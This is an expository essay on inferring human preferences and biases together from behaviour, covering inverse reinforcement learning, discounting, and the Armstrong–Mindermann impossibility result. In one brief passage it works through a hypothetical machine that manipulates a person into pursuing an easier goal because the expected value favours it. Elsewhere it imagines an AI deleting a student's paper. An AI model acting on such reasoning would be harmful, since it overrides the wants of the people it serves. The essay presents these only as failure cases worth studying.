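# Inferring Human Biases and Preferences Together from Behaviour

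## The problem of learning what people want when they make mistakes

Preference inference tries to work out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how households would respond to a tax that no government has tried. Machine-learning researchers use it to give a system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

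Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people do what is best for them, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the counterexample of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. A model of this person's habits may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

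### Wants, planners and policies

A *reward function*, written R, describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state. Economists call this utility. The smoker's R might put a large value on healthy lungs at sixty and a small one on the pleasure of a cigarette. A *policy*, written π, is the rule describing what the person does in each situation, and it is all that an observer can learn from behaviour alone. For example, the smoker lights up with the morning coffee and at the bus stop, but not in the doctor's waiting room.

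The *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour the learner observes. The demonstrator's *planner*, p, is the process that turns their reward function, R, into a policy, π. It includes deliberation as well as every bias, habit and limitation that affects how they act on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π. A *decomposition* of the observed policy is any pair of a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

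The smoker's policy has at least two natural decompositions. In one, R ranks cigarettes above health and the planner makes no mistakes. In another, R ranks health above cigarettes and the planner gives far too much weight to the next ten minutes. Both produce the same smoking, so a learner can't tell them apart by watching how much the person smokes. The difference matters because an assistant that accepted the first would keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes, while one that accepted the second would help throw them away. As Daniel Filan said when he interviewed the researcher Rohin Shah on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, a learner can't figure out what people are trying to do without figuring out how they are trying to do it.

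### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, much better than it suits cleaning a table, where nobody knows what numbers to use. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers the reward function from behaviour.

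Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for not simply copying a person's behaviour: the machine may have to outperform the person, or act in situations where nobody has observed the person. Copying would also reproduce the person's mistakes, such as smoking.

To run a planner backwards, a learner has to know which planner to run. Perfect rationality is too brittle an assumption, since a single slip would then have probability zero under the true reward function. The standard repair is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions have exponentially higher probability:

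P(a|s) ∝ exp(α Q(s,a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted. The number α is the precision of choice. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows the person comes closer to always picking the best action. For any two actions a and b, the formula gives

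ln [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = α [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

so only differences in Q matter. Say α = 1 and a is worth one unit more than b. The log-odds are then 1, the odds are e to 1 (about 2.72 to 1), and a person with just these two options chooses a 73 percent of the time. If the gap is two units the figure rises to 88 percent. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is much of the model's appeal.

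Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person never makes mistakes. Each option carries a small extra payoff that only the person sees, so the choices look random to an observer. The other 27 percent of choices might therefore be mistakes or good decisions made for reasons the observer can't see, and the formula fits equally well either way.

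*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning a reward function from people's choices between pairs of language model outputs, still calls noisy rationality the standard model of human decision-making. It also points out that a fixed precision treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise, which leaves no room for systematic bias.

Random slips average out over enough observations, but systematic mistakes like the smoker's do not. Suppose the smoker lights up on 95 mornings out of 100. The log-odds of smoking are ln 19, or about 2.9, so under a noisily rational model with α = 1, smoking is worth about 2.9 units more than abstaining, with the damage to health already counted. Any other α above zero would change the size of that difference but not its sign, because the formula implies that the action a person takes most often in a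 given situation is the one that serves them best. Data from another thousand such mornings would only strengthen the mistaken inference.

### The main systematic biases

*Myopia* means planning only a limited number of steps ahead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulate a myopic agent on a small map. The agent walks straight to a modest reward nearby because reaching the best one would take more steps than it plans ahead.

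Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a person multiplies the value of a reward d periods away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly delay reduces value. This factor drops steeply over short delays and flattens over long ones, so preferences can reverse as time passes. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. If k = 1 and delays are counted in days, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the person would rather wait for the larger sum. Once the 30 days have passed, the same person takes the $100. The preference switches when the smaller payment is nine days away. An exponential discounter, who multiplies by one constant factor for each day of delay, never reverses like this, because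 an extra day reduces value by the same proportion whenever it falls.

Economists mostly use a simpler version, which Laibson named *quasi-hyperbolic discounting* in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Its discount factors are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is the ordinary discount factor per period and β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of everything later than now. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, values that Laibson plots, delaying a reward from now to the next period reduces its value by about 41 percent, and each further period reduces it by 1 percent. His example is a person who wants to start saving hard next year but, when next year arrives, wants to put it off for another year.

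The money example illustrates the arithmetic of discounting better than the psychology. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, point out that discounting applies to when a person enjoys something, not to when they are paid. Anyone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment adds more to their wealth, however impatient they are. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculation but involved no delay, which suggests that some of the apparent impatience is difficulty with the calculation. Laibson (2010) gives a cleaner example in a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which compares the choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour with the same choice a week later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounters tend to choose the shorter massage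 when they could have it now, but the longer one when both are at least a week away.

Such a person's behaviour depends on whether they foresee the reversal, as well as on how they discount the future. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that its preferences will change, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts the changes correctly. Many people are probably somewhere in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate naivety with a person who wrongly predicts, hundreds of times, that she will quit smoking tomorrow.

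Evans and colleagues illustrate each type with a person walking to lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop, and gives in. Her walk fits neither goal, because she never reaches the cafe and an identical branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, foresees that she would give in on that route and takes a longer one to the cafe.

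*False beliefs* could also explain Beth's detour. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer route is closed today. Someone who wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure would walk exactly as Beth does, find the door locked, and settle for the cafe. This person's self-control could be fine, and so could their planning, given what they believed. Bad memory can also make sensible choices look irrational. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models seemingly irrational behaviour as sensible choice by an agent that remembers imperfectly.

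### What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway, an example of what psychologists call the planning fallacy. Most people would see at once that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the time required and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

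The designers might respond by building in a bias, but if they choose the wrong one, they may be no better off. If they choose hyperbolic discounting, for example, the learner expects the student to chase immediate rewards, so it infers from the long nights of writing that the writing itself was the reward. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that then deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can have the pleasure of writing it again. A mismatch between the assumed model of a person and the true one is called *misspecification*.

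In *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, a conference talk on the same work, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues repeat an objection that Christiano made to noisy rationality in 2015. A learner that does not know how the person went wrong cannot correct the error, so it can do no better than the person did. Doing better was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward function.

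### Ambiguity with and without mistakes

Even a perfectly rational demonstrator's behaviour does not fully determine their rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward, in a task whose length the person cannot change, leaves the best policy the same, and so does doubling every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly regard this as harmless, because neither change alters which outcomes the person prefers, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not alter which of two days is warmer.

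*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change of the same kind. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′, where γ is the discount factor per step. Without discounting, this is like giving someone five points when they enter a room and taking five back when they leave. The additions cancel along any path except at its two ends. If Φ is zero wherever the task finishes, every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with the 1999 proof that shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

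The reward function remains ambiguous even when behaviour is noisy. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noisily rational behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and changes on outcomes that never occur. The ambiguity also remains when the demonstrator's bias is known. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a matching result for sophisticated agents, with a version of shaping adapted to how they discount.

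How much this matters depends on what the reward function is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough for computing an optimal policy. It may not be good enough for predicting behaviour after the environment changes, since Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in the old environment can predict different behaviour in the new one. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

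When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is worse than an unknown constant or scale in the reward function, because a smoker who loves cigarettes and a smoker who wants to quit rank the outcomes in opposite order. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function can fit the behaviour, and they argue that watching the person in many more tasks need not help. They measure how much the ambiguity matters by *regret*, the value lost, according to the true reward function, by following a given policy instead of the best one. A machine that works from a rescaled copy of the smoker's reward function incurs no regret, but one that wrongly decomposes the behaviour into a planner and a reward function can incur almost any amount.

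Can a learner infer both biases and preferences from the same behaviour, without someone specifying the biases in advance? In technical terms, the question is whether the planner and the reward function are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine them uniquely.

Behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, cannot separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. Any method must therefore start with *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. The next step is to check, for each bias, whether the available data can identify both the bias and the preferences under those assumptions. It makes sense to fit a model only after this check. The model can use a short list of named biases, as Evans and colleagues do, or a neural network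 that learns the whole planner, as Shah and colleagues tried. The last step is to test the model on more than its predictions, since it could predict every cigarette a smoker smokes and still be wrong about whether the smoker wants to smoke.

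## What behaviour alone cannot settle

In 2015, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a version of the problem that leaves out every practical obstacle. The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must use these to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and thought researchers had made very little headway on it.

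The table covers much more than the smoker's habits, including what they would pay for a cigarette after a long flight and how they would answer a friend who asked whether they wanted to quit. The observer can use it to predict the smoker perfectly and may still have no idea how to help. Researchers normally choose between models by checking which one predicts best, but here the best predictor is the table, which doesn't mark any of the smoker's actions as mistakes. Christiano doubted that a model of people's mistakes would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He expected simple error models to work for narrow tasks, such as driving, but probably to fail for designing a city or running a company.

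Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that part of this difficulty is purely logical.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their observer also knows the person's whole policy and exactly how each action changes the world. Each action in each state has a reward between −1 and 1, and a planner can be any function from reward functions to policies. The policies are deterministic only to keep the notation simple.

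By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Observing π therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π.

Counting the planners in a small example shows that the theorem does not depend on the odd planner used in this proof. Suppose the smoker has two states, at home with a coffee or in the doctor's waiting room, and two actions, smoking and abstaining. The smoker's policy is to smoke at home and abstain in the waiting room, which is one of four possible policies. If the reward for each action in each state can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner is then a table with 81 rows, one for each reward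 function, and each row contains one of the four policies.

For each of the 81 reward functions, exactly a quarter of all possible planners map that function to the smoker's policy. This is true whether the function favours healthy lungs or cigarettes. An observer who starts out thinking that every planner is equally likely, whatever the smoker wants, will therefore learn nothing about those wants from the smoker's behaviour.

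Armstrong and Mindermann express the general point with a formula:

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p)

Calculating how probable the behaviour is if the person wants R requires P(p), the probability of each planner, which the behaviour does not supply. This gap has been compared to Hume's claim that facts about what is the case do not imply anything about what ought to be.

### Three degenerate decompositions

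Some of the decompositions that fit the smoker's behaviour are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of these by working backwards from the policy, and use them in the rest of their argument.

The *indifferent planner* from the proof, p_π, outputs π regardless of the reward function, so it fits a reward function that is zero everywhere. The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other action. The *anti-greedy planner*, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it fits −R_π.

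| | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Greedy planner, R_π | Anti-greedy planner, −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke at home | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Abstain at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke in the waiting room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain in the waiting room | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three versions produce the same smoking. In the indifferent version, the smoker wants nothing. In the greedy version, the smoker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. In the anti-greedy version, the smoker makes the worst possible choice every time. A machine that maximised the zero reward function would have no reason to do anything. One that maximised R_π would help the smoker carry on as before, and one that maximised −R_π would take cigarettes away from the smoker at home and offer them in the waiting room.

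The anti-greedy version is a special case of a construction that works for any planner p. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats a reward function the way p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two sign changes in −p(−R) cancel, which gives p(R). Every decomposition (p, R), including the true one, therefore has a counterpart (−p, −R) that produces the same behaviour with the opposite reward function.

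### More situations do not help

Watching the smoker in more environments can resolve the ambiguity if the smoker is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that optimal behaviour across a rich enough class of environments determines a person's preferences, apart from a harmless constant and scale factor.

More observations do not help identify the reward function when the planner could be anything. Suppose the observer also sees the smoker abstain in an airport. There are now 729 possible reward functions and eight possible policies, and for each reward function, exactly an eighth of all planners fit the behaviour. The new observation eliminates half of the remaining planners for every reward function.

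Assuming that a person has the same planner in every environment would let the observer exclude some strange planners, but not the twin. If p and R together predict what the smoker does in every environment, then −p and −R make the same predictions in every environment, including ones that nobody has built yet.

A person has only one reward function, so their behaviour in every environment shows only how their planner responds to that function, and the observer doesn't know which function it is. To see how the planner responds to other reward functions, the observer would have to watch the same person pursue different goals that the observer already knew, which some learning methods try to arrange. Observing more environments does help once the observer has restricted the planner, for example by assuming noisy rationality.

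### What a wrong choice can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann write the regret of a machine that follows a policy π from a state s, under a reward function R, as

Reg(π,R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

where V*_R(s) is the expected total reward from the best policy and V^π_R(s) is the expected total from π. They rely on a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

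The largest possible regret, D, occurs under some reward function R and equals the gap between the best and worst totals that any policy can get under R. A policy that does well under R does badly under −R, and its regrets under the two always add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

Suppose a machine makes the smoker's two decisions each day, one at home and one in the waiting room. The largest possible regret is 4, because each decision could yield −1 when 1 was available. Tossing a coin for each decision keeps the expected regret to at most 2, half the maximum, whereas making definite choices could result in a regret of 4.

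The bound concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a machine will probably do badly, or that inverse reinforcement learning does badly in practice. The smoker's behaviour cannot rule out the disastrous reward functions, but other knowledge about people might make them very unlikely. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, and recommended putting more emphasis on the argument about simplicity.

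Even a very unlikely reward function can cause trouble if a machine has some influence over the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can either leave someone alone or manipulate them, by anything from advertising to brain surgery, into pursuing a new goal perfectly. The person's behaviour afterwards would fit both the view that the machine had overridden their wants and the view that they were rational all along and want different things in these circumstances. Suppose the machine gives the rational view a probability of 1 percent. The person's original goals are hard to achieve and yield 10 points at best. The machine picks a new goal that is very easy to achieve and yields 100 points, and the manipulated person still scores 9.5 on the original goals. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so the machine manipulates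 the person.

### Why simplicity does not help

People often deal with ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but nearly everyone continues it with 10. Theorem 1 is one of a family of *no free lunch* theorems, which show that a learner with no assumptions has no grounds for favouring one answer over another. Most of these theorems stop mattering once the learner gives more weight to simple answers, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Theorem 1 still matters.

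They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs a description of x. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program.

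Complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the smoker's true planner and reward function, and every other decomposition takes thousands of pages. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that any reasonable language should be able to express briefly:

- f₁(p) = (p, 0) attaches the zero reward function to a planner.
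- f₂(R) = (p_g, R) attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
- f₃(p, R) = p(R) runs a planner on a reward function and returns the policy.
- f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) reverses the sign of both.
- f₅(π) = p_π turns a policy into the indifferent planner for that policy.
- f₆(π) = R_π turns a policy into the reward function for obeying it.

Any planner and reward function that fit the smoker, however complicated, can be converted into three degenerate pairs. Applying f₃, then f₅, then f₁ gives the indifferent planner with zero reward. Applying f₃, then f₆, then f₂ gives the greedy version, and then applying f₄ gives the anti-greedy one. Each conversion adds only a few lines to the program for the original pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these three conversions, nor f₄ on its own, ever increases complexity by more than c bits.

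By Proposition 7, all three degenerate decompositions in a c-reasonable language are within c bits of the simplest decomposition that fits the behaviour. The proof is to convert the simplest decomposition into each degenerate one. If the simplest has a program of 1,000,000 bits and c is 200, no degenerate decomposition needs more than 1,000,200 bits. By Proposition 8, (p, R) and its twin (−p, −R) are also within c bits of each other, because f₄ turns each into the other.

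Both proofs are correct, but they don't yet show that Occam's razor gives the wrong answer. A 200-bit difference is tiny in a million-bit program, but a prior that halves with each added bit would make the shorter program 2²⁰⁰ times as probable as the longer one. If the sensible decomposition were the simplest, a learner with this prior would easily find it. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft raised a similar objection to an earlier version of the result, which became less impressive as its constant grew.

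Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length. This seems to penalise the greedy version, because R_π has to run the whole policy again for every action it scores. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it remains fast. They also sketch a way to make the other two almost as fast, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, because the zero reward function is the simplest possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy version. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could still use the indifferent version in some situations and the greedy version in others, and adjust the split until the planner and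 reward function were about equally complex.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove

A simplicity prior favours a degenerate decomposition only if the reasonable one is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. They call a decomposition "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and anyone who could define that precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

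Their main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a huge amount of detail about mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. This bias is called anchoring, and a full decomposition has to specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects this particular person. Given p and R, one can calculate how much the person loses in every state by acting as they do. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate decompositions, since the loss is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy versions and the same at every step for the anti-greedy one.

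They also argue that judgements of rationality vary too much to follow from behaviour alone. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If sensible people can decompose the same behaviour differently, then each decomposition reflects the person who produced it as well as the person observed. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, and have not found one.

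Theorem 1, the regret bound, and Propositions 7 and 8 all have proofs, but Conjecture 9 does not. Without Conjecture 9, only Proposition 8 supports the case against Occam's razor.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the argument proves too much, because it would work just as well against physics. Physicists explain everything that happens by combining initial conditions with laws, much as a decomposition combines a reward function with a planner. One degenerate explanation starts with an empty void and has a single law that lists every event in the history of the universe. Another puts the whole history in the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can be written using the shortest program that generates the history, so both are within a few bits of the simplest explanation.

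The arguments for Conjecture 9 also have counterparts in physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that the bare list of events does not, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. If this reasoning were sound, Occam's razor could not find the laws of physics, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept on these grounds. Choosing the wrong explanation would also matter. For example, under a law that merely lists events, changing the conditions changes nothing, which implies that publishing the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been safe.

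Kokotajlo also pointed out that the sensible decomposition might be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. This is consistent with Proposition 7. The degenerate decompositions all contain the policy, and the shortest program for the policy might run the person's real planner on their real reward function. In that case the degenerate decompositions would be slightly longer than the sensible one, so a search that began with the shortest programs would reach the sensible one first.

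If so, the arguments for Conjecture 9 do not establish it. The sensible decomposition may be very complex, but so is the policy, and the relevant comparison is between the lengths of their shortest programs. The decomposition does contain more information than the policy, but so does every program that outputs the policy, because it also specifies a particular way of calculating it. This includes the shortest such program, whose length is by definition the policy's complexity. Kokotajlo still suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, but he didn't think Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it.

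### What survives the objection

Armstrong replied that physicists and preference learners have different goals. With unlimited data and computing power, a physicist could predict everything and would have nothing left to do, but a preference learner would still have to separate wants from mistakes. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he discusses two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter, because a physicist can use either theory to make the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between describing people as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends, and doing so in order to give them what they want.

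Kokotajlo answered that physicists want to know what would have happened under other conditions, as well as what will actually happen. That is fair, but physicists can set up new conditions in a laboratory and observe the results, and they have seen the same laws act on many different starting points. Nobody can replace all of a person's preferences with a known set and watch the same planner act on the new ones.

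Armstrong also defended Conjecture 9, arguing that the sensible decomposition determines both the policy and a detailed account of the person's mistakes, so it must be at least as complex as the two together. He compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into an image and another that unpacks into the same image plus an unrelated, elaborate one. The second file must be larger. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the account of the mistakes, so the two images are related.

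Kokotajlo is right about the logic. Armstrong eventually claimed only that nobody has found a simple route from behaviour to an account of mistakes, and that this is evidence that none exists. Another participant added that a great many decompositions must be about as complex as the right one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right one were the simplest. These are decent reasons to believe Conjecture 9, but it remains unproven.

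Proposition 8 is much harder to escape. The pair (−p, −R) need not be longer than (p, R), because a program that looks for the action with the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest, and writing −1 for health and 1 for illness takes as much space as the reverse. Kokotajlo responded that any scientific theory has a doctored version in which two changes cancel out, and that scientists reasonably ignore it because it is slightly longer. But if a language does need a few extra bits for one of the two pairs, a quirk of notation decides whether the machine helps the smoker or harms them. An arbitrary sign is harmless in physics because the two changes always cancel in the predictions, whereas a preference learner gives R alone to a machine to maximise, so nothing cancels. In *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong says that most arguments for radical scepticism,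 such as Descartes's demon, do not matter in practice, but he treats human preferences as an exception.

One could assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This very weak assumption excludes the twin, and Armstrong agreed that about two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate decompositions. But the assumption is normative, because no behaviour could confirm it. Armstrong also expected that slightly less absurd decompositions would replace the excluded ones.

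In one decomposition, the smoker values health but gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, but only where cigarettes are involved, gives a second decomposition in which the smoker loves smoking and behaves sensibly in the rest of life. Assuming that people are mostly rational does not rule out the second decomposition. If anything, it favours it, because a smoker who loves smoking makes fewer mistakes than one who wants to quit.

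Another commenter suggested using what people say. Someone who remarks that they would be exercising if they were more rational seems to be separating their own preferences from their biases. Christiano's lookup table already contained every such remark. Armstrong replied that speech is also behaviour, and the observer still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Looking inside the person

Two people who behave identically might still think differently, so knowing how a person reaches decisions could help narrow down their preferences and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She would lose only if Bob had four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which fits two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will.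 Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

Anyone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she wants money or Bob. If the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she wants Bob.

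Armstrong is cautious about how much an agent's structure reveals about its preferences. In a later talk he drew a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences jointly lead to actions, then erased the labels. The two occupied equivalent positions, so a viewer could swap them and the diagram would still fit. Daniel Filan suggested that a richer notion of preference might help, since preferring something usually makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary. He said that knowing the agent's structure had eliminated a huge number of possibilities, but not nearly enough. The variables in a human brain aren't labelled, and Alice's procedure reveals what she wants only if the variable called "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning.

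## Choosing the assumptions that separate bias from preference

One way to find out whether Alice wants money or Bob is to read her decision procedure, an approach Armstrong and Mindermann sketch in their Appendix C. In a footnote, they mention an easier way, which is to watch her play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards. If she knows she is winning and still folds, she presumably wants Bob to win. But this conclusion assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and plays sensibly in the second. Reading her decision procedure also requires assuming what its variables mean.

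Since behaviour alone rules out no reward function, every method needs assumptions to separate bias from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. A learner could assume that the person is close to rational, that they use the same planner across similar tasks, that their reward is already known in some tasks, that their bias is one of a short list, or that people's own judgements of their mistakes count as evidence. Each assumption excludes some wrong decompositions but is false of some people.

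### Three reasons to pay more for chocolate

Armstrong compares the anchoring experiment, in which the digits of a social security number influence what people will pay for chocolates, with two experiments he has not run but whose results he feels sure of. In one, people pay less when the vendor is very rude. In the other, they pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones.

Suppose the difference is $4 in all three experiments. A learner that sees only the prices finds the same pattern each time. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the taste a preference and the effect of the digits a bias, because nobody claims to enjoy paying prices close to a number they have just seen. People would probably disagree about the rude vendor, because rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but someone might reasonably not want to reward it.

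Armstrong (2020) adds in *Learning human preferences* that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike other biases, such as hindsight bias or racial bias. A learner that sorted these effects by form might therefore group anchoring with a liking for sugar.

Whether something is a preference and whether a machine should satisfy it are separate questions. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of economic research that models people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Those forces can include preferences that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare. For example, an economist could accept that buyers dislike rude vendors and still leave that dislike out of the welfare calculation.

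### Assuming that people are close to rational

Suppose an observer watches someone make 20 yes-or-no decisions, each either right or wrong by that person's own preferences. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of right and wrong decisions. If the observer assumes that at least 15 decisions were right, only 21,700 combinations remain, about 2 percent. This assumption rules out the explanation that reverses every preference, because at least 15 decisions would then be wrong.

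The remaining combinations include every possible set of up to five mistakes, as well as no mistakes at all. The assumption limits the number of mistakes but doesn't help the observer find them. If the observer also treats fewer mistakes as more probable, the combination with no mistakes becomes the most probable.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a case where this assumption could do financial harm. Studies by Odean and Barber found that small investors lose much of their return to transaction costs because they trade so often. An observer who assumes that investors are rational has to conclude that they enjoy trading enough to pay for it. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest checking whether these investors would bet that the shares they buy will do better than others. If they would, they are probably misjudging the shares.

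Even a perfectly rational person's choices would not fully reveal what is good for them. In an earlier article, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. If this person's wellbeing depends on the options available as well as the outcome, they might be happiest if someone imposed the painful death without offering any cake. Their choices could not refute this, because offering a choice changes the situation. Common sense rules it out, but it is less help with a person who always shares when they can. They may enjoy sharing, or they may share only to avoid guilt and be happier with no opportunity to do so. Both motives are rational and produce the same behaviour.

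### Starting from a reward the observer knows

Kőszegi and Rabin propose a method for inferring mistakes and preferences together. The observer starts with decisions where it is safe to assume what the person wants, infers the person's beliefs from them, and compares those beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs are wrong, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret other decisions.

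Their main example is a fair coin that has just landed heads six times in a row. A woman can bet on tails, in which case she wins $1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up, or on heads, in which case she wins $1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up. Let q be the probability that she gives to tails. Betting on tails is better for her only if

0.45q > 0.55(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 0.55. If she bets on tails, she has revealed a false belief about a fair coin. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

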